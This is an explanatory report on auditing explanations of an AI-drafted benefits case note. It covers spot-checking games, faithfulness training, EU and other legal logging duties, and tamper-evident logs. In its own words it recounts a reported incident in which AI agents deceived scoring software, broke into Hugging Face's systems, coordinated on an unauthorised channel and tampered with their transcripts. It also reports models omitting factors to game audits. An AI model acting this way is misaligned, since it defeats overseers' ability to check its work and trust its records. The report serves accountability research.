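The model can avoid the first penalty by reporting the true influence. The second comes from random variation in the tests, so even a truthful report loses points. For example, three tests of a factor with an influence of 0.5 can give 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, but never 0.5. If the verifier checks every factor with a fixed probability, this second penalty is the same whatever the model reports, so a truthful report gets the best average score.

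### Why silence can pay

Proportional checking instead makes the probability of a check depend on the report:

probability of checking factor j = k × pⱼ / (sum of all reported importances)

where k is the number of checks. If the model reports 0 for everything, Zhang and colleagues assume that the verifier checks nothing.

We calculated this example ourselves, using their formulas. Suppose the missed appointments and the complaint each have an influence of 0.5 on the remark about the claimant's engagement. The auditor can check one factor with three tests, so the noise penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083.

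| What the model reports | Average score, proportional checking | Average score, report-independent checking |
|---|---|---|
| The truth: 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| Silence: 0 and 0 | 0 | −0.333 |

Under report-independent checking, the auditor picks one of the two factors at random, regardless of what the model reports. A model that reports nothing receives a penalty of 0.25 for the wrong report plus 0.083 for noise. Under proportional checking, it receives no penalty because the auditor doesn't check anything.

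An auditor could easily reject a report that names no factors, but a model can also gain by naming one real factor and omitting another. Suppose the appointments have an influence of 1 and the complaint still has 0.5. If the model reports both truthfully, the auditor checks the complaint a third of the time, and the average score is −0.028. If the model names only the appointments, the auditor always uses the single check on them, and the score is a perfect 0.

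The noise penalty is zero when a factor's influence is exactly 0 or 1, since every test then gives the same result. All the influences in the paper's hiring example are 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues write that a rational agent would report 0 for every factor under proportional checking, but by their formula, reporting the true influences would score equally well.

Giving the model a bonus for each checked factor that it had reported discourages it from omitting factors, but also rewards it for reporting factors that had no influence. Suppose the bonus is 0.25 and the claimant's address has no influence. If the model gives the address an importance of 0.3, it loses 0.09 when the auditor checks the address but gains the 0.25 bonus. Reporting any importance between 0 and 0.5, the square root of the bonus, raises its score. Zhang and colleagues prove that any positive bonus has this effect, as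 long as the model also reports some other factor.

Checks that depend on the report can work in other settings. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, studied students who grade each other's work while a teaching assistant checks some of the grades. In one example with three graders per assignment, the assistant had to check 50% of assignments when every grader was checked with the same probability. Varying the probability with the reported grade reduced this to 18%. In their model, however, students earn a reward only if the assistant checks them and agrees, so they have nothing to gain by avoiding a check. To calculate the right probabilities, the assistant must also know how common good assignments are and how accurately students grade, and an auditor of case notes will rarely have equivalent figures.

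### Reserving some checks

Zhang and colleagues propose a mixed rule that reserves a share α of the checks for factors chosen without regard to the report:

probability of checking factor j = α × k/m + (1 − α) × k × pⱼ / (sum of all reported importances)

where m is the number of factors. The total number of checks stays the same. On average, truth scores better than complete silence if α is greater than

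α* = 1/(1 + B), where B = (Σ Δⱼ)(Σ Δⱼ²) / (m Σ Δⱼcⱼ)

and cⱼ is the noise penalty for factor j. In the example with two factors of influence 0.5, the reserved share must exceed 25%. With ten tests per factor, the noise penalty is smaller and about 9% is enough.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated an agent that always chose the report with the best average score, using influences measured in 4,000 model answers. With 10% of checks reserved, it reported about 98% of factors truthfully. Under proportional checking, it reported 63.1% truthfully and set the other 36.9% to zero. With a bonus added, it exaggerated 63.1% of factors. The matching figures suggest that this 63.1% had no influence. If so, the truthful report for them was zero, and under proportional checking the agent also reported zero for every factor that did have influence.

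The result did not depend much on the scoring formula. With two other standard formulas, proportional checking again led the agent to omit factors, and a 10% share again brought truthful reporting back to about 98%.

However, a 10% share would not be enough for many other inputs. The table applies the formula for α* to invented cases.

| Factors in the input | Reserved share needed, three tests per factor | Reserved share needed, ten tests per factor |
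|---|---|---|
| Two, each with influence 0.5 | 25% | 9% |
| Two, each with influence 0.1 | 75% | 47% |
| Ten, two with influence 0.5 and the rest with none | 63% | 33% |
| 98, two with influence 0.5 and the rest with none | 94% | 83% |

In a long file, the reserved checks mostly fall on irrelevant sentences, so they rarely catch a silent model. A truthful report still directs the proportional checks to the two noisy factors, and the model is penalized for them.

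The simulation probably needed only 10% because most of its factors had a measured influence of exactly 0 or 1, and so had no noise penalty. Some of those measurements may be misleading. A factor with a true influence of 0.5 gives the same result in all three tests a quarter of the time, and the simulation would then treat it as noise-free.

The auditor could also correct the score by adding D̂ⱼ(1 − D̂ⱼ)/(n − 1) for each checked factor. With at least two tests, this cancels the noise penalty on average. A truthful report would then score 0 on average, and it would be the best report if the reserved share were above zero. This follows from the formulas above, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

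Even a rule that makes truth the best policy on average can miss a particular omission. Suppose an auditor makes ten checks on a file with 98 factors and reserves 10% of them. A factor that the model doesn't mention then has about a 1% chance of a check. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a general condition for deterring false reports. If truthful and false reports cost the same to produce, it is

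probability of detection × (gain + penalty) ≥ gain

If the chance of detection is 1%, the penalty has to be about 100 times the gain to offset it. Purely proportional checking has no chance of detecting an unmentioned factor, so no penalty is large enough in that case. For a single disputed note, the auditor should therefore test the complaint directly rather than wait for a random check.

### Tests on five models

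Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen and two DeepSeek models on 200 questions from each of four datasets. They first asked the models for honest importance ratings, without offering a reward, and checked every factor three times. The table shows 1 minus the average squared error, so a perfect report scores 1.

| Dataset | Factors | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | Numbers in the problem | 0.965 |
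| HotpotQA, questions that require several documents | Paragraphs | 0.783 |
| BBQ, questions designed to reveal social bias | Descriptions of people and their situation | 0.709 |
| StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions | Supporting facts | 0.458 |

A report that gives every factor 0.5 always scores at least 0.75, because its squared error is at most 0.25. On BBQ and StrategyQA, the models' ratings were therefore worse on average than this uninformative report. The scores also depend on how the tester divides the input into factors. When Zhang and colleagues merged the five BBQ factors into two broader ones, the average score rose to 0.794 on the same data.

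The models were then told to maximise their reward and choose from a list of possible reports, including the truthful one and one that set everything to zero. When the list showed each option's expected reward, the models overwhelmingly chose the all-zero report under proportional checking and the truthful one under report-independent checking. This is weak evidence about strategy, since the models were told to pick the highest number shown.

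When the prompt described the checking rule but left out the expected rewards, the models chose the truthful report much less often. Reserving random checks therefore can't be relied on to make current models truthful unless something else, such as training, teaches them what the rule rewards. Unlike in a real audit, the models also did not have to work out what had influenced their answers, because the list contained the correct importances.

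In another test, the models played repeated rounds and saw their scores after each one. Under proportional checking, they omitted more influential factors and their reports were less accurate. The difference was clearer for the two strongest models, which played 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of the effect's direction, because the models did not consistently find the best strategy.

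### Rewarding disclosure in training

Training can teach a model to respond to rewards for how it explains its answers. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or a hint into questions and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded explanations that mentioned the insertion when it had changed the answer and left it out when it hadn't.

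This reward can also favour a model that never mentions insertions. If 90% of them had no effect, that model would be rewarded 90% of the time. Cheah and colleagues therefore balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. For inserted words, the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B.

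The training carried over to new datasets but much less to other kinds of insertion. Training on inserted words helped Llama somewhat in disclosing hints, with a correlation of 0.18, but did not help Qwen, and training on hints did not help with inserted words. The influences were also measured on the models before training, so some of the improvement may reflect changes in their answers. An auditor shouldn't assume that a model trained to disclose hints would also disclose the effect of a complaint in a claimant's file.

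OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a more direct change to the reward. After its main answer, the model writes a separate "confession" about whether it broke instructions or cheated on a test. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, so honestly admitting a fault increases the reward instead of being penalized. However, a confession about misconduct doesn't show an auditor which parts of a file influenced a sentence.

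### Checking a case note

Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as changed if it did not exactly match the original after minor clean-up. This suits numbers and yes-or-no answers, but a new draft of a case note will nearly always differ in wording. Every factor would then appear to have influence close to 1, and a model that rated every factor as important would score almost perfectly. This game therefore needs a scalarizer for free-form output.

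Exact matching may have affected one of the paper's examples. A model answered a question about sales of a Roald Dahl story with "Not provided in the text." The answer counted as changed when any of the ten paragraphs was altered, although the model had named only one as important. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model was mistaken about what it depended on. But under exact matching, a reply such as "Not stated" would also have counted as a change, so the paragraphs may not have mattered.

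*Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, measures change as 1 minus the similarity in meaning between the old and new answers. For the benefits note, the auditor could use the narrower measure suggested earlier and count the new drafts that still mention the missed appointments.

The auditor also has to separate influence from random variation between drafts. In the earlier example, the remark about engagement appeared in 80 of 100 drafts from the original file. If the auditor starts from a draft that contains the remark and changes an irrelevant detail in the file, about 20% of new drafts will lack the remark. The detail would appear to have an influence of 0.2 unless the auditor also reran the unaltered file for comparison. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the temperature to zero.

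As with leave-one-out, duplicates such as the attendance sheet and the letter each get a measured influence of zero, so a model loses points for correctly naming the sheet as its source. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changing one factor at a time misses such interactions.

### The audited party's interest

The organisation that runs the model may also have an interest in which explanation is given. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a developer looking for faults in its own system with a bank explaining a refused loan. The developer wants an accurate explanation. The bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has little reason to reveal a weakness. A benefits office defending a disputed note is in a similar position.

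Bordt and colleagues and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) both point out that an audited party can also shape post-hoc explanations to suit its interests. Bordt and colleagues conclude that testing a system's decisions directly is usually better than testing its explanations. Their technical argument concerns decisions based on tables of personal data, but the advice also makes sense for a case note. For example, the counterfactual test measures the complaint's effect on the drafts without relying on the stored explanation.

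For random checks, the auditor also needs to control the list of factors. A factor missing from that list, such as the sample note in the assistant's instructions, will never be checked.

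## What laws require in records, and what one investigation learned from them

Some laws require organisations like the benefits office to record what an AI system did, and others require them to explain a decision to the person it affects. An office could meet both duties without finding out why its assistant wrote a particular sentence.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

Suppose the office is in the European Union. Most duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Here the company that supplies the assistant is the provider, and the office is the deployer.

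The logging rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation in use.

The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A benefits assistant has no such list, so whether its logs must contain the full prompt and the draft depends on what monitoring requires. The article doesn't mention explanations or attribution scores.

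Article 12 concerns what the system can record. Article 19 separately requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, sets a different rule.

The claimant in the example disputes the note after a year. An office that deleted its logs after six months would have met the minimum, but would struggle to argue that six months was appropriate if people can challenge its notes for longer than that. The requirement also covers only logs "under its control". If the assistant runs on the provider's servers, the office may have only the finished draft, while the provider has the prompt and the model version.

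All this assumes that the assistant is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including evaluating people's eligibility for public benefits, but a listed system is not classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider of a note-drafting tool might well claim this exception. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, though, and writing a sentence such as "She has shown little engagement with the process" looks a lot like profiling.

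A provider that relies on the exception must still document its assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an overview from FPF, a think tank on privacy and technology.

### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

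The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging duties because technical standards and many of the national authorities responsible for enforcing the Act were not ready on time. The table gives the dates for systems listed in Annex III.

| Provision | Who owes the duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12, ability to record events | Provider | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
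| Article 19, keeping logs | Provider | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(6), keeping logs | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86, explaining decisions | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the logging duties start on 2 August 2028.

Article 86 seems to keep its original date of 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in a later chapter. An unofficial copy of the amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, still has that date as the general rule, and a copy of *Article 86* from before the Omnibus also gives it.

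Even so, Article 86 may have little effect for now. It covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so one could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The counterargument is that Annex III already describes these systems, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

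The amended Article 111(2) also exempts providers and deployers of high-risk systems that were in use before the new Chapter III date, unless a system's design later changes significantly. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that started using its assistant in 2026 might therefore not have to give explanations under Article 86 until 2030, unless the design changed significantly after December 2027. Providers often replace the language model behind a service, which could end the exemption if it counts as a significant change.

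Technical standards should eventually make the logging duty more concrete. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies wrote for the Act and the EU has listed in its Official Journal. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. ISO and IEC have also drafted an international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, but following it doesn't create this presumption unless the EU also adopts it as a harmonised standard.

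### Explaining a decision

Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of what the system contributed to a decision and what the decision was mainly based on. The right applies when the deployer took the decision on the basis of the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure, subject to exceptions in other laws.

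The article fits the benefits example well because it applies even when a human makes the decision. If the assistant is high-risk and a caseworker relies on its note to reduce someone's payments, the claimant can ask for an explanation. The claimant's case is weaker if the caseworker read the file and ignored the note, because the decision would then hardly be "on the basis of" the output.

The office could answer: "An AI assistant drafted a note from your file. A caseworker read it and reduced your payments because you had missed two appointments." This answer gives the system's role and the main element of the decision without saying what led the assistant to write the note. Adding that the assistant had relied on the attendance sheet would be a causal claim, which the article doesn't require and the office might be unable to support.

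#### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a narrower rule. It gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (2024) reviews a long dispute among scholars over whether these words entitle people to an explanation of their own case or only to a general account of how the system works.

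In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a customer's right to an explanation of an automated credit assessment (case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). A mobile phone company had refused the customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of the assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a technical description of every step, because the customer could not be expected to understand either.

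The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much a change in their data would have changed the result. This counterfactual explanation is much closer to leave-one-out than to Shapley values, which don't in general predict the effect of changing an input. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

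The words "actually applied" also suggest that an explanation has to be faithful to how the system worked as well as convincing. But the case concerned a credit assessment, whose inputs and result are much easier to specify than those of a case note. It is unclear what "procedure and principles" a court would expect an office to describe for free-form output.

This right may not cover the benefits note, because it mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Nannini explains that in the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the court held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score. By analogy, a note could count if caseworkers nearly always followed it without opening the file. If a caseworker checks the attendance sheet and forms an independent view, the decision probably falls outside the rule, and Article 86 would be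 the more useful right for the claimant.

#### The UK and the United States

Guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, comes closest to mentioning attribution scores. Its *Documentation* page covers AI-assisted decisions, including those where a caseworker reads an AI-drafted note. The page advises organisations that use "black box" models to document which supplementary tools they use to explain them, and how these tools give meaningful information about the reasons for a particular outcome. It also says that staff who see the results should see indicators of the tools' limitations and uncertainty. Coloured highlights without these indicators would not meet this advice.

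The ICO also suggests tracking every update to a model, so that an organisation can explain how one version reached a decision and why another might differ. But it lets organisations choose which of its suggestions they need, and it expects less detail for a system that recommends films than for one used in recruitment. An office could follow the guidance without computing any attribution scores. The guidance predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which changed the UK's rules on automated decisions.

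In the United States, the best-known duty to give reasons applies to credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the decision. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. If a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed.

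A loan officer might refuse a loan because an AI-drafted summary describes the applicant's income as irregular. The lender would then have to give irregular income as a reason, but wouldn't have to explain why the model described it that way. If the lender bases its decision on a scoring model, the reasons must relate to factors the model actually scored. A lender can use attribution scores to select the reasons, but Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method. These duties come from the statute and the regulation, so they would remain if the regulator withdrew its separate guidance about AI. They don't apply to benefits decisions, which don't involve extending credit.

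None of these rules requires an organisation to store attribution scores. Nannini cites work by Panigutti and colleagues that suggests why requiring them would be premature: current explanation methods can be unstable, there is no standard way to evaluate them, and they may make people rely too much on a system's suggestions.

### An investigation that relied on records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attempt to reconstruct what the agents did and why. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

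The investigators had far more material than the benefits auditor. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, containing the agents' actions and unedited written reasoning. It also gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on a channel they were not supposed to have. Attribution scores were not among the investigators' main sources.

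#### Gaps in the record

The first set had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were a poor basis for judging what the agents were doing the rest of the time. After METR pointed out this kind of limitation in its drafts, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for any agent that used the main message channel. Some of these were already in the first set. The investigators say the extra data led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

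They had both the channel's messages and the transcripts, so they could test how complete the new set was. They drew 100 messages at random from the channel and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts had gaps, so the set captured only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the channel.

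The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover them all with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI had retrieved. The investigators could then put the events in order, but the times in the report are approximate.

More seriously, the agents had tampered with some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries in which an agent had disguised what it was doing. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They considered extensive undetected tampering unlikely but couldn't rule it out, since successful tampering might leave no trace. The messages could also have been altered, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them by the time OpenAI copied them on 20 July. A benefits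 assistant that only drafts notes can't tamper with records in this way, but one that can also edit files might be able to.

#### Reading the records with AI

Three people couldn't read this much text in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents produced over a thousand pages of reports and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

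The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary of a deceptive action did not make clear that the action was deceptive. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators on purpose. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but had to trust the analysis agents' reports to a considerable extent.

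Some estimates also depended heavily on definitions. An automated classifier found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier counts used looser criteria, which included some other ways of interfering with the scoring, and gave about 50%.

#### What they concluded about motive

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to learn how the software that scored the agents' work operated, rather than by the more obvious goal of stealing the benchmark's answers.

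The records support this. The attack grew out of a joint project to deceive the scoring software, which the agents had been discussing for days. Many of them were confident that their own task was impossible, so they didn't expect to find a legitimate solution. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents' written reasoning also indicated that they knew the attack was outside their task and joined because they thought it would help the group.

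This agreement between messages, actions and reasoning is better evidence than a single stated reason, like the one in the benefits record. But the agents wrote both the messages and the reasoning, and tests have shown that written reasoning can leave out factors that changed an answer. METR's wording sometimes reflects this, as when it reports that the agents' "verbalized reasoning" about altering transcripts was always about deceiving the scoring software, not people. That leaves open whether the agents had motives they didn't write down.

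A counterfactual test could have provided stronger evidence, such as giving new agents a full description of the scoring software and observing whether they still tried to break in. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. If the provider had withdrawn the model that wrote the benefits note, an auditor would likewise have a detailed record but no way to test a causal claim on the system that produced the note.

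METR calls its answers preliminary and is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. It doesn't know why many agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. It is also unsure why the agents tried to hide their actions from the scoring software but didn't seem worried that the software might read their reasoning. METR suggests that the agents may have learned this in training, or from what they had read about how such software works.

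#### Who controlled the investigation

OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from METR's report. It also limited the report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

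The investigators wanted AI companies to keep inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they credit OpenAI with answering questions and sharing more data on request. Still, readers can't independently check the claims that rest on unpublished transcripts.

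The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR had called for investigations of this question in July. METR wanted outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause, and it acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The July transcripts could show what the agents did and what they wrote about it, but tracing the behaviour to its origin would also require training records.

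## What to log so that an auditor is not misled

METR's investigators could establish what the agents did in July more firmly than why they did it. A benefits office faces the same problem on a smaller scale. "On 25 March the software sent this file to the model and received this draft" describes an event that an auditor can check against stored copies. "The attendance sheet led the model to write this sentence" is an inference someone made later with a method that may be wrong. If a log presents both the same way, the auditor may think the inference is as well established as the event.

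Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose keeping a lasting record of how an organisation builds and uses a model. They note that this record establishes the order of events but doesn't show that one caused another. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications that use language models, adds that logging an output doesn't establish that it is correct.

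In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that an auditor can check a claim about an AI agent only if the claim names its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it, and who writes them. "The assistant based this sentence on the attendance sheet" fails this test because no record of an ordinary run would settle it. The office can make a narrower claim, for example that deleting two sentences from the file made the draft sentence much less likely, and keep the supporting measurements.

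### What an auditor needs to repeat the run

The log should hold the exact text the model received. This includes the office's standing instructions, which may contain the sample note, and the file's contents in their original order. If the software shortened a long file to fit the model's limit, the auditor needs the shortened version. A link to the claimant's current file isn't enough, because caseworkers will have added to it since.

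If a search tool selected passages from the file, the log should include every passage the tool gave the model, even those the draft doesn't cite. The log should also include the decoding settings, such as the temperature and the maximum length, and the provider's exact version identifier for the model. A product name is too vague, since a provider can change the model behind it.

Some assistants can also call tools, for example to look up an appointment or send an email. The log should include the details and result of each call. A lookup that returned "cancelled by office" and one that returned an error would lead an auditor to different conclusions about the same draft. Zhao points out that the minimum audit fields in one draft internet standard include the requested action but omit details such as an email's recipient.

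The office should keep both the model's draft and the note that the caseworker approved, because the caseworker may have changed the model's "one appointment" to two. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an assistant drafts notes for doctors and a hospital later finds delays in follow-up care. To investigate, the hospital needs to know which version of the assistant was active, what instructions it had, and how often doctors accepted its suggestions with few changes. The office should also keep discarded drafts, so that if a caseworker asked for three and kept the harshest, the auditor can see the other two. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable chat transcripts, treats an edited prompt or a regenerated answer as a separate branch of the conversation.

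Offices can't count on existing software to record all this. A study of machine-learning projects, cited in the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), found that their code has the most logging statements for training and the fewest for deployment, the phase that produces case notes. According to *LAAF*, records that link each output to its model version, prompt, retrieved passages and settings are still emerging and have no standard format.

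#### When the original model is gone

An office that hosts its own model can still run ablations after the developer retires it, if the office keeps the weights. The weights of a model with eight billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An office that uses a commercial service usually has to run ablations before the model is retired.

If the provider returns token probabilities, the office should store them for the tokens in the draft. If the provider hides them, nobody can measure how likely the original sentence was, and tests have to rely on new drafts. Stored probabilities also help an auditor check whether the model is still the same. If the logged log-probability of a sentence is −2 and the auditor gets −6 from the same input a year later, the model or its settings have probably changed, so new attribution scores would explain a different system. A match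 is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because two versions could agree on one sentence.

Some calculations can be repeated without the model. In *MARS* (2026), a malware analysis system, a language model makes claims about a program and fixed rules turn those claims into a score. Anyone with the stored claims can recompute the score. Recomputing it doesn't show that the claims are correct, and the model might make different claims if asked again.

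The office can apply this to ContextCite by storing the measurements behind the weights. For each altered file, the log would list which sentences were present and the resulting logit. For 32 versions of a 98-sentence file, the log would take up less than a kilobyte. An auditor could then recompute the weights and see how badly the linear formula fits. They could also examine the eight or so versions that lacked both the attendance sheet and the letter, which might reveal duplicates even long after the provider had retired the model.

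### Labels for an explanation

Two explanations can highlight the same sentence but mean different things, so each explanation needs labels that stay with it when someone copies it into a report.

| Label | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Input attribution, citation or self-explanation | Taking a supporting passage for a cause |
| Method | Leave-one-out | Treating the scores as shares of the credit |
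| Text explained and scalarizer | Log-probability of the first sentence | Comparing the scores with ones based on text similarity |
| Sources | Sentences in the claimant's file, without the instructions | Assuming that the test covered the sample note |
| Removal rule | Deleted, or changed to "attended" | Confusing a missing entry with a kept appointment |
| Number of ablations | 32 random versions of the file | Overestimating how thorough the search was |
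| Variation across runs | Lowest and highest score in five repeats | Treating noise as a ranking |
| Date and model version | 25 March 2026, same version as the draft | Using a new model to explain an old note |
| Test result | Log-probability before and after removal | Trusting a method's average for this particular note |

Most of these labels take almost no extra work to record, because the software already has the information when it computes the scores, but variation and test results need extra runs.

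The log should also record the exact request that produced a self-explanation and whether the model wrote the explanation before or after the draft. If the explanation contains quotations, the software should check that they appear in the file. *SAE-Audit* (2026) reports a test in which two language models made predictions about 250 clinical trials and supported them with quotations attributed to the trial protocols. Between 16% and 19% of the quotations could not be found in the protocols. Searching for a quotation takes little computation, but a match shows only that the file contains those words.

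Offices may also use a language model to turn attribution scores into a readable paragraph, which can introduce new errors. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a credit-risk system that does this with fixed settings, so that the same scores should always produce the same text. It warns that "Determinism is not fidelity" and proposes automatic checks that:

- every factor in the text was among the factors the model received
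- the text gives the right direction for each factor, such as raising or lowering risk
- the text names the factor with the largest score.

These checks compare the paragraph with the scores, so they can't detect an error in the scores themselves. The label should therefore name the check. "Explanation verified" could mean that the quotations exist, that the prose matches the scores, or that removing the sources changed the draft. For example, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, checks whether a system's reasons are consistent with the applicant's résumé and states that this doesn't establish whether they reflect the model's internal computation.

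### Explanations that fail or disagree

If the office computes several explanations and keeps only one, the log can mislead even if every label is accurate. Suppose a noisy method has a 30% chance of ranking the attendance sheet first when the sheet had no influence. After five attempts, the chance that at least one ranks it first is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. An auditor who sees only an attempt that ranked the sheet first would have no reason to doubt it. The office should number each attempt as it starts and log them all, including those that stopped with an error or gave an implausible answer.

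An auditor can also learn from disagreement between attribution methods. In the three-sentence file, leave-one-out and Shapley values disagreed about the two sentences on missed appointments. An office that kept only the Shapley values would lose the evidence that the model needed just one of those sentences.

Duplicates, knowledge from training and influence through earlier sentences can all give a source a low score even when it played a role in the output. A suitable label for a zero is therefore "no measurable effect when removed alone" rather than "not used", which the test cannot establish.

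The log should also distinguish among sources that scored zero, sources that scored below the highlighting threshold, and sources that nobody tested, because all three look the same on a highlighted page. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, similarly requires records of actions to distinguish a missing record from evidence that no action occurred. Zhao uses the verdict "undecidable" when a necessary record is missing, and requires the auditor to name that record. This verdict would suit a benefits note whose model no longer exists: "Whether the sample note influenced this sentence is undecidable, because nobody tested it before the provider retired the model."

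Keeping everything makes the record longer, so fewer people will read it. The office could put the main result and its limits on the first page and the other attempts on later pages. The limits belong next to the highlights because readers often accept a wrong answer when it comes with a convincing explanation.

### Protecting the record from later changes

The office has an interest in the outcome of a dispute, so an auditor will want to know whether anyone changed the record afterwards. The usual protection is a hash, a short code that software computes from a text. Changing "cancelled by office" to "did not attend" would produce a completely different code. A hash chain links the entries:

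hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the code of the previous entry. If someone alters entry 40, its code no longer matches the one that went into entry 41.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades this protection on four levels. At level 0, people can change entries without detection. At level 1, they can't delete or reorder entries, but no code protects the contents. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures, which let outsiders check the record without relying on the original system. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

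A hash chain alone doesn't stop the person who runs it from altering the log. In the code that Ojewale and colleagues published, the chain starts from a fixed word and uses no secret key. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could change entry 40 and recompute every hash from there on, or delete the last ten entries, and the chain would still pass its check. The paper suggests signatures or an outside timestamping service for stronger protection. Signatures don't fully solve the problem if the office holds the key, because it could sign the altered log.

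The solution is to regularly give the latest code to someone outside the office. Any later change to entries made before a handover would then conflict with the outsider's copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes the same point about a cloud provider's protected logs, which are reliable only if the reader trusts the provider. That assumption fails when the provider is a party to the dispute.

#### Missing entries

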